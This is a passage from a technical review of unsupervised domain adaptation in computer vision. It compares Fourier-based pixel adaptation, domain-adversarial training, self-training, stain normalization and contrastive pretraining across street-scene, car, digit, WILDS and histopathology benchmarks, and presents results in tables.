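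The setting β controls the size of the square, which extends β times the image's height and width in each direction from its centre. At β = 0.09 the square covers about 3% of the frequencies, and at β = 0.01 it covers 0.04%. Larger squares make the image look more like the target but add visible artefacts, so Yang and Soatto kept β at 0.15 or below.

They trained a segmentation network built on ResNet-101 and compared it with CyCADA's score on the same type of network:

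| Method, GTA5 → Cityscapes | mIoU |
|---|---|
| CyCADA | 42.7 |
| Fourier swap alone, β = 0.09 | 44.6 |
| With a penalty on uncertain predictions | 45.0 |
| Average of three networks with different β | 46.8 |
| With two rounds of self-training | 50.5 |
| Upper bound given by Yang and Soatto | 65.1 |

Self-training uses a network's confident predictions on target images as labels for further training. Averaging, self-training and the penalty contributed nearly 6 points of the full method's score, so only the 44.6 measures the effect of the swap.

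The size of the square made little difference. With the penalty on uncertain predictions, β = 0.01 gave 44.6 and β = 0.09 gave 45.0, so most of the benefit evidently came from a few very low frequencies.

Yang and Soatto do not report a score without adaptation, but *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) lists 37.1 for a source-only network in its comparison with methods of that period. Measured from that baseline, the swap alone closed about 27% of the gap, compared with 20% for CyCADA and 48% for the full method. These percentages are approximate because the baseline comes from another study.

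The 27% figure likely understates the low-level part of the gap, since the swap cannot smooth a rough road or remove camera noise. But it could also overstate it, because pairing each game image with random photographs makes the training images more varied, which can help even if the new colours don't match the target. A control using amplitudes from unrelated photographs would separate the two effects, but Yang and Soatto did not include one.

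They conclude that adversarial methods are "not effective at managing low-level nuisance variability". The comparison with CyCADA is an odd basis for this, because CyCADA also translates the pixels. Some adversarial methods did about as well as the swap. *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* lists 45.5 for ADVENT, which applies a discriminator to maps of the network's uncertainty at each pixel, and 46.5 for PatchAlign. It is safer to conclude that a simple, fixed correction of colour and brightness can match many complicated training methods.

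### Recognising cars by day and night

Street-scene experiments do not settle whether feature alignment fails because the images differ at a low level or because it mismatches the classes. *Gotta Adapt 'Em All* (Tran, Sohn and colleagues, 2018) tested the two explanations separately. It trained a ResNet-18 network to recognise 431 car models in labelled web photographs and tested it on surveillance images of 181 of those models. The surveillance images were taken from a higher viewpoint, looking down, and about a third were taken at night.

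Two methods changed the source images. The first warped the existing pixels of a photograph to imitate a higher camera position, using key points on the car and knowledge from 3D models. The second, an extended CycleGAN, produced a daytime and a night-time version of each photograph.

They also changed how DANN aligns features. In their class-aware version, the classifier has one extra output, "target", alongside the 431 car models, and there is no separate discriminator. The classifier learns to assign surveillance images to the extra output, while the feature extractor learns to prevent this. Because the outputs compete, the gradient pulls each surveillance image's features towards the car models it already resembles. With an ordinary linear discriminator, the gradient pushes all target features in the same direction, whatever car the image shows.

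The table gives accuracy on the surveillance images:

| Method | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 72.7% | 19.9% |
| Viewpoint warp | 78.6% | 35.9% |
| Day and night translation | 78.2% | 45.7% |
| Warp and translation | 84.1% | 71.0% |
| DANN | 75.6% | 30.3% |
| Class-aware DANN | 76.7% | 74.1% |
| Warp, translation and class-aware DANN | 85.8% | 81.1% |
| Trained on labels from both domains | 98.9% | 98.1% |

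The unadapted network's accuracy was 53 points lower at night than by day. The difference in lighting, a largely low-level shift, is the obvious cause. Ordinary DANN recovered only 10 of those points, which looks like the failure that Hoffman and colleagues described. But feature alignment could handle the change in lighting once it took account of the classes. Class-aware DANN reached 74.1% at night, within 3 points of its own daytime accuracy, without changing any pixels.

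In daytime, class-aware DANN gained only 4 points, while the two image changes together gained 11. Half of that advantage depended on the viewpoint warp, which corrects geometry rather than colour or contrast. So in this study, feature alignment handled much of a low-level shift, and changing the pixels helped with a high-level shift.

CycleGAN alone could not change the viewpoint because it kept the geometry of the original photograph. When Tran and colleagues loosened its design to allow larger changes, the translated images lost details needed to tell car models apart. The warp avoided this loss because it only rearranges existing pixels.

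Image changes and feature alignment also had different weaknesses. Ordinary DANN's accuracy fell sharply after a few passes through the data. Class-aware DANN was more stable, but on average about 30 of the 181 car models never appeared among its predictions. With the image changes alone, only 2 models were missing, and with everything combined, about 10 were. Adding ordinary DANN to the image changes lowered overall accuracy from 79.7% to 78.0%, so poor alignment can undo some of the gain from the image changes.

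Tran and colleagues used about five labelled surveillance images per car model to select their models, so a user without target labels might get worse results. They did this for every method, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the individual figures.

Their digit results follow the same pattern. DANN and the class-aware version both reached 98.0% accuracy when adapting from MNIST to MNIST-M, where only the pixels differ. When adapting from SVHN to MNIST, where shapes and class frequencies also differ, class awareness raised accuracy from 88.7% to 96.2%.

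### Detecting objects in fog and in drawings

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names it. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptive Object Detection using Forward-Backward Cyclic Adaptation*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained a detector alternately on labelled source images and on target images labelled with its own predictions. They also used gradient reversal to align features from an early layer, which mostly carry colour and texture, and repeated each experiment without that alignment.

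The scores below are mean average precision (mAP), which rewards a detector for finding more of the objects and for making fewer false detections. For the game images, the only class is cars:

| Source → target | Source-only | Without early alignment | With early alignment | Gain from alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear streets → foggy streets | 22.9 | 27.5 | 36.7 | 9.2 |
| Game → real streets | 31.2 | 39.2 | 42.7 | 3.5 |
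| Photographs → clip art | 29.5 | 36.0 | 38.5 | 2.5 |
| Photographs → watercolours | 43.2 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 0.0 |

Adversarial alignment helped most on the foggy images, which are Cityscapes photographs with artificial fog, so the objects and their positions are the same in both domains. It added little on clip art, which changes the shapes of objects as well as their colours. One would expect the opposite if adversarial training were especially bad at low-level shifts.

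The watercolours fit this pattern less well. They differ from photographs in colour and texture, yet early alignment did not raise the score. The rest of the method had already raised it by 10 points, perhaps by dealing with the same differences.

An earlier detector, DA-Faster, aligned features of the whole image and of each proposed object. Its score rose from 18.8 to 27.6 in fog but fell from 27.8 to 19.8 on clip art. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to wrongly matched classes. Mismatches happen easily in detection because most of an image is background, so many of the regions that the detector aligns contain no object.

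Adversarial training can work even when the shift is large. SWDA, a later detector, aligned early features, and when aligning later features it gave priority to target images that already resembled the source. It raised the clip-art score from 27.8 to 38.1, almost the same as Yang and colleagues' result. Such gains are also hard to reproduce. The DA-Faster paper reported an improvement of 7.8 points from game to real streets, but the SWDA paper reported a loss of 0.4 for the same method.

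The fog result is compatible with Hoffman and colleagues' narrower argument that aligning higher layers can miss low-level variation, since Yang and colleagues aligned an early layer. DA-Faster's gain of almost 9 points in fog suggests that aligning later features can work too, though the two detectors differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

### The methods that lead now

Scores for adapting from GTA5 to Cityscapes are much higher now than when CyCADA was published, and the leading methods no longer rely on a domain discriminator. *Balanced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes self-training as the dominant approach. In self-training, a teacher network labels the target images for a student network, a setup similar to the teacher and student in French and colleagues' self-ensembling. *VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) uses the same confidence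 threshold as French and colleagues, 0.968.

| Method | Main approach | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptSeg (2018) | Adversarial alignment | 42.4 |
| ADVENT (2019) | Adversarial alignment | 45.5 |
| ProDA (2021) | Self-training | 57.5 |
| DAFormer (2022) | Self-training with a transformer | 68.3 |
| MIC (2023) | The same, with parts of target images hidden | 75.9 |
| Rein++ (2025) | Self-training with a large pretrained model | 78.2 |
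| VFM-UDA++ (2025) | Self-training with a large pretrained model | 79.8 |

MIC gives the student a partly hidden image and trains it to match the teacher's labels for the whole image, so the student has to use the surrounding scene. *Masked Representation Modeling for Domain-Adaptive Segmentation* (2025) added a training task to MIC and raised its score to 77.5. In *Rein++*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025) train less than 1% of a pretrained model's weights and use images that mix parts of both domains.

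Feature alignment is still used in other forms. Englert and Dubbelman add a loss that keeps the student's features close to those of the pretrained DINOv2 on both source and target images. In *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau (2026) compute an average DINOv3 feature for each class from the labelled source images. They then train the network to place each pixel's features near the average for its class, using guessed labels for target pixels. Unlike DANN, this method aligns the domains class by class. Together with better guessed labels, it improved on a strong baseline by 1.3 points.

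Pixel adaptation is also still used. Many self-training methods paste parts of source images into target images, and *Pulling Target to Source* (2023) reuses Yang and Soatto's Fourier swap.

*AFRDA* (2025) criticises adversarial alignment for ignoring classes, which is the first of the two reasons Hoffman and colleagues gave for its failures. But the table does not compare adversarial alignment and self-training fairly, because the networks improved at the same time. ProDA used ResNet-101, and its 12-point lead over ADVENT better indicates what self-training contributed. Much of the later rise came from transformers and pretraining, and none of these comparisons includes an adversarial method built on DINOv2.

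Pretraining has also raised the baseline. Englert and Dubbelman's unadapted network scored 71.8 after training on GTA5 alone, higher than CyCADA's target-trained network at 67.4. Adaptation raised this to 79.8, closing 61% of the gap to the target-trained score of 85.0. Some of the remaining gap may come from the data sets' different labelling conventions rather than from domain shift. In places, the adapted network's labels looked more accurate than the official ones.

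Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, measured how much the same method adds when the labelled source data are more varied:

| Labelled source data | No adaptation | With adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 71.8 | 79.8 | 8.0 |
| GTA5 and two other synthetic sets | 79.7 | 81.5 | 1.8 |
| One set of real street images | 77.7 | 80.3 | 2.6 |
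| Three sets of real street images | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

Adding two more synthetic sets improved the unadapted network almost as much as adaptation had. But when Englert and colleagues replaced one of the synthetic sets with another, the unadapted score fell by 3.8 points and the adapted score by only 0.7, so adaptation gave some protection against a poorly chosen source.

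## Medical scanners, field cameras and pretrained models

Researchers built the digit and street-scene benchmarks by pairing data sets that already existed or that they could generate. But a hospital that installs a tumour detector faces whatever shift its own scanner, stains and patients produce. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested DANN and other methods on shifts of this kind in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*.

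### How the extended WILDS benchmark works

WILDS is a collection of ten data sets in which the domains are real hospitals, cameras, countries and so on. Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of them. Three of the eight are image classification tasks:

- **Tissue slides (Camelyon17).** The model decides whether a small patch of a lymph-node slide contains tumour. Three Dutch hospitals supply the labelled source images, and a fifth hospital is the target.
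- **Satellite images (FMoW).** The model names one of 62 types of building or land use. It trains on images from before 2013 and works on images from 2016 onwards.
- **Wildlife cameras (iWildCam).** The model names the animal in a photograph from a motion-triggered camera. It trains on 243 cameras and works on 48 others.

The fourth hospital in Camelyon17 supplies labelled images for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and the other data sets have similar validation domains. Researchers can therefore tune a method on a shifted domain without using target labels, which was not done in most of the digit experiments. They still need labels from at least one extra hospital or group of cameras.

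Sagawa and colleagues tried ten random combinations of settings for each method on each data set. Except in the first row below, every method also trained on images with random changes to colour, contrast, sharpness and position. The satellite score is accuracy in the region of the world where the model is least accurate. The camera score is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. The F1 score for a species combines the share of its photos that the model finds with the share of the model's identifications of that species that are right.

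| Method | Tissue slides | Satellite images | Wildlife cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only, images unaltered | 70.8 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| Source-only | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV pretraining | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| Trained with the hidden labels | not available | 58.7 | 44.0 |

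CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features in the two domains. FixMatch and Noisy Student are forms of self-training. FixMatch updates its predicted labels at every training step, while Noisy Student updates them only after a network has finished training. SwAV learns features from unlabelled images before any training on labels.

Altering the training images raised accuracy by 11 points on tissue slides but by only 1 to 2 points on the other two tasks. This makes sense because random colour changes imitate the differences in stain between hospitals, but no simple change to a photograph imitates a new forest or species.

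DANN lost almost 14 points on the tissue slides and made almost no difference on the other two tasks. Hoffman and colleagues would predict this pattern, since the tissue slides have the most low-level shift of the three, but other features of the benchmark could also produce it.

### Why the tissue result is hard to interpret

Half of the labelled tissue patches contain tumour, but Sagawa and colleagues drew the unlabelled patches at random from whole slides and expect about 95% of them to be normal. The resulting label shift is severe and comes only from how they sampled the patches.

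If DANN had aligned the features perfectly and classified the source without error, it would have labelled half of the unlabelled target patches as tumour, although only about 5% are. Even if it found every tumour patch, it would have mislabelled 45 of every 95 normal patches, or 47%. The test set contains equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so if normal patches there behave like the unlabelled ones, accuracy could be at most about 76%. Successful alignment would therefore have done worse than the source-only network, which scored 82.0%.

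DANN's actual score was lower still, at 68.4%. Scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9 points for DANN and 7 for the source-only network. Batch normalization may also have contributed to the low score. DANN and CORAL normalized labelled and unlabelled patches together, and both did worse than the source-only network. Noisy Student and SwAV, which did better, normalized them separately, using a different mean and spread for each domain. The methods also differ in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

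The comparison between data sets has further problems. The tissue network started from random weights, while the satellite and camera networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Siry and colleagues' digit experiments suggest that DANN usually benefits from pretraining. The camera data had no unlabelled images from the 48 target cameras, so DANN aligned the source with images from 3,215 other cameras, and any benefit on the target cameras depended on that alignment carrying over.

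DANN also did badly on tasks that didn't involve stains or scanners. Its score for predicting the biological activity of molecules, a task that uses no images, fell from 28.3 to 20.4. When it estimated household wealth from satellite images of African countries, the correlation with the true values fell from 0.49 to 0.33.

Sagawa and colleagues checked that their implementation of DANN worked by testing it on DomainNet, a standard benchmark of objects in different visual styles. When they trained on photographs and tested on sketches, DANN raised accuracy from 35.9% to 39.4%. For this test they followed the usual practice of choosing the settings with target labels. The gain shows that the implementation can work, but it does not show whether DANN did better on sketches than on tissue because of the type of shift or because of the tuning.

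WILDS results cannot show which kind of shift DANN handles best, because several things change at once in every data set. A new hospital may have different patients as well as a different stain. A new camera brings a new background, new lighting and a different mix of animals. Researchers cannot keep the animals the same and change only the lighting, as MNIST-M does with digits. WILDS is instead a test of the more practical question of whether a method helps when all these things change together, and DANN did not help.

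### Correcting the stain

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue to make their structure visible. The usual pair of dyes turns cell nuclei blue and the surrounding tissue pink, but the exact shades depend on the laboratory. Researchers can address this variation before any feature alignment, either by giving all the slides similar colours (stain normalization) or by training on slides with randomly altered colours (colour augmentation).

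Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, compared these approaches by training 760 networks on four tasks. They trained each network on slides from one hospital in Nijmegen. One task was finding tumour in Camelyon17, where they tested the networks on slides from the other four hospitals.

Their stain augmentation estimates how much of each dye every pixel contains, changes the two amounts at random and turns the result back into a colour image. It leaves the cells where they are. The networks that used it also trained on images with random changes to scale, sharpness, brightness and contrast.

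They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random tumour patch a higher tumour score than a random normal patch. Guessing gives 0.5. These are averages over the four unseen hospitals:

| Stain normalization | Rotation and mirroring only | With stain augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 0.87 | not tested |
| Separating the dyes | 0.88 | 0.93 |
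| Lookup table based on cell nuclei | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Trained neural network | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Without normalization, stain augmentation raised the average from 0.64 to 0.96. The extra changes to scale, sharpness, brightness and contrast cannot explain this gain, because a network trained with those changes alone averaged 0.61. Discarding the colour raised the average to 0.87, and randomly varying the brightness and contrast of the greyscale images raised it to 0.95. Differences in colour therefore caused most of the drop in performance on this task, making this one of the clearest cases of harmful low-level shift in real data.

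At one hospital, the network trained with brightness and contrast changes but no colour changes had an AUC of 0.18, meaning it usually gave normal patches higher tumour scores than tumour patches. A change of stain had partly reversed the classes, so an alignment method starting from that network could easily match tumour with normal tissue. With stain augmentation, the AUC at the same hospital was 0.97.

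Across all four tasks, the highest-ranked combination used mild stain augmentation and no normalization. Tellez and colleagues concluded that normalization is unnecessary for good results. It also took between 22 minutes and more than three and a half hours per whole slide, depending on the method. However, they set the augmentation strength by looking at example images, so it depended on some knowledge of how stains vary.

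### Domain-adversarial training on tissue slides

Tellez and colleagues did not test domain-adversarial training, but Lafarge, Pluim and colleagues had already compared it with both kinds of colour correction in *Domain-adversarial neural networks to address the appearance variability of histopathology images* (2017). They trained a small six-layer network to find dividing cells in breast cancer slides, using eight patients' slides from one laboratory, and tested it on 50 patients' slides from two others.

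For stain normalization, they used a physical model of how dyes absorb light:

I_c = I_0 · exp(−A_c1 · C_1 − A_c2 · C_2)

I_c is the brightness of a pixel in colour channel c, and I_0 is the brightness of the light before it passes through the tissue. C_1 and C_2 are the amounts of the two dyes, and A_c1 and A_c2 measure how strongly each dye absorbs that colour. The method estimates all of these from an image, keeps the amounts of dye, and redraws the image with the same A values for every slide, so that the same amounts of dye always produce the same colours.

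Their colour augmentation was simpler. It multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1 and added a random offset of up to 10 brightness levels in either direction.

Their version of DANN differed from the usual one because it had no target images. Lafarge and colleagues treated each of the eight training slides as a separate domain, and the discriminator had to name the slide that a patch came from. They hoped that features free of differences between these slides would also be free of differences between laboratories. The discriminator received features from both the second and the fourth layer. The table gives F1 scores:

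| Method | Same laboratory | Unseen laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Stain normalization | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| DANN | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Colour augmentation | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Colour augmentation and DANN | 0.62 | 0.62 |

DANN recovered 22 of the 28 points that the uncorrected network lost at unseen laboratories. Stain is the most prominent difference between the slides, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that feature alignment generally can't handle low-level shift. The experiment also had no unlabelled target set whose class proportions could distort the alignment, whereas WILDS did.

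Colour augmentation did slightly better than DANN, but with three runs of each method and standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05, the difference could be due to chance. The two combined did as well at the unseen laboratories as at the original one. Lafarge and colleagues suggest that DANN helped with differences other than colour. The remaining combinations all included stain normalization, and none scored above 0.53. The researchers suspect that normalization made the training slides so uniform that the network overfitted to them.

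*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Classification of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images* also found adversarial training more robust than colour normalization for classifying prostate cancer slides from different institutions.

*Learning Domain-Invariant Representations of Histological Images* (Lafarge, Pluim and colleagues, 2019) extended the same group's comparison. For detecting dividing cells, colour augmentation with DANN again did best at unseen laboratories, with an F1 of 0.61. In a second task, outlining cell nuclei, the network trained on breast, liver, kidney and prostate tissue and was tested on bladder, colon and stomach tissue, so the test images differed in content as well as colour.

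Stain normalization with DANN was the best combination on the unfamiliar tissues, scoring 0.85. Adding DANN to either kind of colour augmentation lowered the score. The training images for this task came from many hospitals and already varied a lot, which may be why normalization helped here but hurt performance in the first study. The best correction depended on how varied the training data were, so neither study supports a fixed ranking of methods.

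Lafarge and colleagues also discuss where to attach the discriminator. Like Hoffman and colleagues, they warn that aligning only a late layer may leave the early layers almost unchanged. But attaching the discriminator to an early layer may cause the network to overfit to the differences among the training slides. They present this as an assumption to be checked for each task. They attached it early in their own networks, after the second pooling layer, where each feature depends on a square only 12 or 16 pixels wide.

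They add that the discriminator should not receive too wide a view. If its input includes whole structures, it may identify a slide by its tissue type, and the feature extractor will then learn to discard information that the task needs. A narrow view restricts alignment to small-scale appearance, which is suitable when slides differ in stain.

### Good adaptation without aligned features

All of these adversarial methods are based on the assumption that the features should not reveal the domain. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Connect, Not Collapse* that a network can adapt well even when its features clearly separate the domains.

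Their method is contrastive pretraining. A network receives two randomly altered copies of the same image, perhaps with different crops and colours, and learns to give them similar features and to give copies of different images different features. This stage uses unlabelled images from both domains. The network then trains on the labelled source images in the ordinary way, with no discriminator or loss term that compares the domains.

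The table gives target accuracy. All the methods used the same strong image alterations, and none of the networks compared in the first three columns used ImageNet pretraining:

| Task | Source-only | DANN | Contrastive pretraining | The same, with extra domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, average of 12 pairs | 37.7% | 45.8% | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| Living-17 | 63.3% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 82.0% |
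| Entity-30 | 52.5% | 57.5% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 55.2% | 75.4% | not tested |

Living-17 and Entity-30 use different varieties of the same animals or objects as source and target. STL-10, like CIFAR-10, is a collection of small photographs.

Contrastive pretraining did about as well as DANN on DomainNet and better on the other three tasks. The pretraining in the last column also used unlabelled images from related domains, so the comparison with DANN is not fair, but it shows a practical advantage of pretraining, since one round can serve many target domains.

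Shen and colleagues then measured how easily a classifier could tell the domains apart within a class. On DomainNet, its error was 7.5% with the contrastive features and 13.6% with DANN's. With the contrastive features, the error for telling two classes apart within a domain was similar, at 7.0%. The two domain errors correspond to proxy distances of about 1.7 and 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 2. So DANN's features were also far from aligned, and DANN gained 8 points over the source-only network while only partly mixing the domains.

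### Why separate domains need not hurt

The explanation depends on how often random alterations make one kind of image look like another. Shen and colleagues use four kinds of image: clock sketches, butterfly sketches, clock photographs and butterfly photographs. The sketches have labels and the photographs do not. Four numbers describe how strongly the alterations connect these kinds:

- ρ connects images of the same class and domain.
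- α connects the same class in different domains, such as a clock sketch and a clock photograph.
- β connects different classes in the same domain, such as a clock sketch and a butterfly sketch.
- γ connects images that differ in both, such as a clock sketch and a butterfly photograph.

Their condition is that ρ is larger than α and β, and both are larger than γ. This is plausible because removing the colour from a clock photograph brings it closer to a clock sketch, and a tight crop can make a clock and a butterfly look alike. Turning a clock photograph into a butterfly sketch requires both kinds of change.

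In this example, contrastive pretraining amounts to arranging the connections in a 4 × 4 matrix and keeping its strongest patterns. The matrix has four patterns, and the strength of each is a sum or difference of the four numbers. Take ρ = 13, β = 6, α = 4 and γ = 2 as an illustration:

| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
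| Constant | + | + | + | + | ρ + α + β + γ = 25 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | ρ + β − α − γ = 13 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | ρ + α − β − γ = 9 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | ρ + γ − α − β = 5 |

A network that can represent only three features keeps the first three patterns and drops the mixed one. A linear classifier trained on the labelled sketches can use only the class feature to separate clocks from butterflies, because the constant and domain features have the same value for every sketch. The class feature has the same sign for clock photographs as for clock sketches, so the classifier labels every photograph correctly. The domain feature still separates sketches from photographs perfectly, but the classifier does not use it.

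The argument fails if the alterations connect the wrong images. If we swap α and γ, clock sketches resemble butterfly photographs more than they resemble clock photographs. The class pattern now has a strength of 5 and the mixed pattern 9, so the network keeps the mixed one. The mixed pattern separates the sketches as well as the class pattern does, but it has the opposite sign for photographs, so the classifier gets every photograph wrong. Contrastive pretraining can therefore swap classes, as DANN can. Whether it does depends on the connections between images, whereas the right and wrong matchings satisfy DANN's objective equally well.

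Shen and colleagues proved a version of this for any number of classes, using random graphs in which every class and domain has the same number of images, which rules out differences in class frequency. They also constructed a case in which contrastive pretraining makes no errors on the target domain, while an optimal solution to DANN's objective misclassifies a third of it. They describe their setting as highly stylised.

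Their experiments give the theory moderate support. They estimated the connections for the 12 DomainNet pairs and fitted a formula based on α/γ and β/γ to the target accuracy. The formula explained 78% of the variation in accuracy, although with only 12 pairs and two fitted exponents, this figure could somewhat overstate how well it works. They also tested the theory more directly by removing images during pretraining. When they kept only the images whose domain was easiest to recognise, which do least to connect the domains, accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size.

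They also compared the directions that linear classifiers used in the feature space. The directions for recognising a class and for recognising the domain were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.02. This proves little by itself, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The similarity between the directions for the same class in the two domains is more informative. It was 0.19 on DomainNet and 0.40 on Living-17.

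This account would explain the WILDS results for SwAV, the contrastive method that Shen and colleagues mostly used. Random colour changes connect slides from different hospitals, because a recoloured slide from one can resemble a slide from another. SwAV reached 91.4% at the target hospital, slightly below its 92.3% at the source hospitals. It trained on unlabelled data with the same surplus of normal patches as DANN's, but did not have to match the overall distributions. On the wildlife cameras, where recolouring and cropping cannot make one location look like another, SwAV did worse than the source-only network. Shen and colleagues say their theory might explain this case, but they did not test it.

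### Is broad pretraining enough?

SwAV succeeded on tissue because it was pretrained on the target hospital's slides. Many users instead start from a model someone else pretrained on a large, general collection. Such models do not necessarily merge the domains either. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to tell DomainNet's domains apart within a class, its error was only 4.6%.

General pretraining also left large gaps in WILDS. The satellite and camera networks started from ImageNet weights, yet training with the hidden labels would have raised their scores by 24 and 12 points. Jiang and colleagues argue that pretraining favors features useful across many tasks and may miss the structure of a particular one, so they expect specific adaptation to remain necessary in many cases.

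Domain-adversarial training may not be the right kind of adaptation. With encoders pretrained on ImageNet, DANN helped on sketches but not on satellite images or wildlife camera photos. Those encoders are older and smaller than the ones in current use. On street scenes, Englert and colleagues found that the gain from adaptation with a modern encoder also depends on how varied the labelled source data is.

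Pathology foundation models learn general features from very large collections of slides, but scale alone has not made those features insensitive to low-level differences between hospitals and scanners. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of these models and found that a classifier could predict the medical centre from their features more accurately than it could predict the type of tissue or cancer.

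This might be harmless by Shen and colleagues' argument, because a classifier can ignore a feature that reveals the hospital. The 2025 study therefore also examined the mistakes of classifiers built on these features. In these models, information about the hospital interfered with information about the disease. The mistakes came specifically from images of other cancer types taken at the same centre, so a slide could get the wrong diagnosis because it resembled other slides from its own hospital.

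The study introduced a robustness index to compare the two influences. Roughly, the index measures whether the images with features most similar to a given image's tend to share its biology or its hospital. A later benchmark called PathoROB applies the index to 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that PathoROB's tests of 20 foundation models found persistent sensitivity to non-biological differences.

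Medical centres differ in surgical technique and laboratory routine as well as in stain and scanner, so these figures reflect several causes. Scanning the same slide on different machines is a cleaner test because the patient, tissue and stain stay the same. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) report in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* that foundation models still show scanner bias on a multi-scanner data set.

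The 2026 paper on contrastive fine-tuning cites another study of identical slides, in which AUC stayed largely stable across scanners but calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, shifted. Suppose a model gives a tumour patch a probability of 0.55 on one scanner and 0.45 on another, and lowers the probabilities of normal patches by the same amount. The ranking, and therefore the AUC, is unchanged, but a hospital that acts on every probability above 0.5 would miss the tumour on the second scanner. Neither model size nor pretraining scale reliably predicted robustness.

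Recent remedies still try to make features less dependent on the scanner, but they can use more information than DANN does. Carloni and colleagues add a contrastive loss while training a foundation model for a particular task. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* proposes SPECTRA, which needs no diagnostic labels. It adjusts a small number of added weights using patches from the same spot on a slide under different scanners and stains.

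Matched patches, which show the same cells scanned on different machines, remove the ambiguity that lets DANN swap classes. Both scans show the same tissue, so a loss that compares them penalises a swap of tumour and normal tissue. This requires scanning the same slides on several machines, which is practical for a pathology laboratory. Wildlife cameras can't provide matched images in the same way, because cameras in different forests can't photograph the same animal at the same moment.
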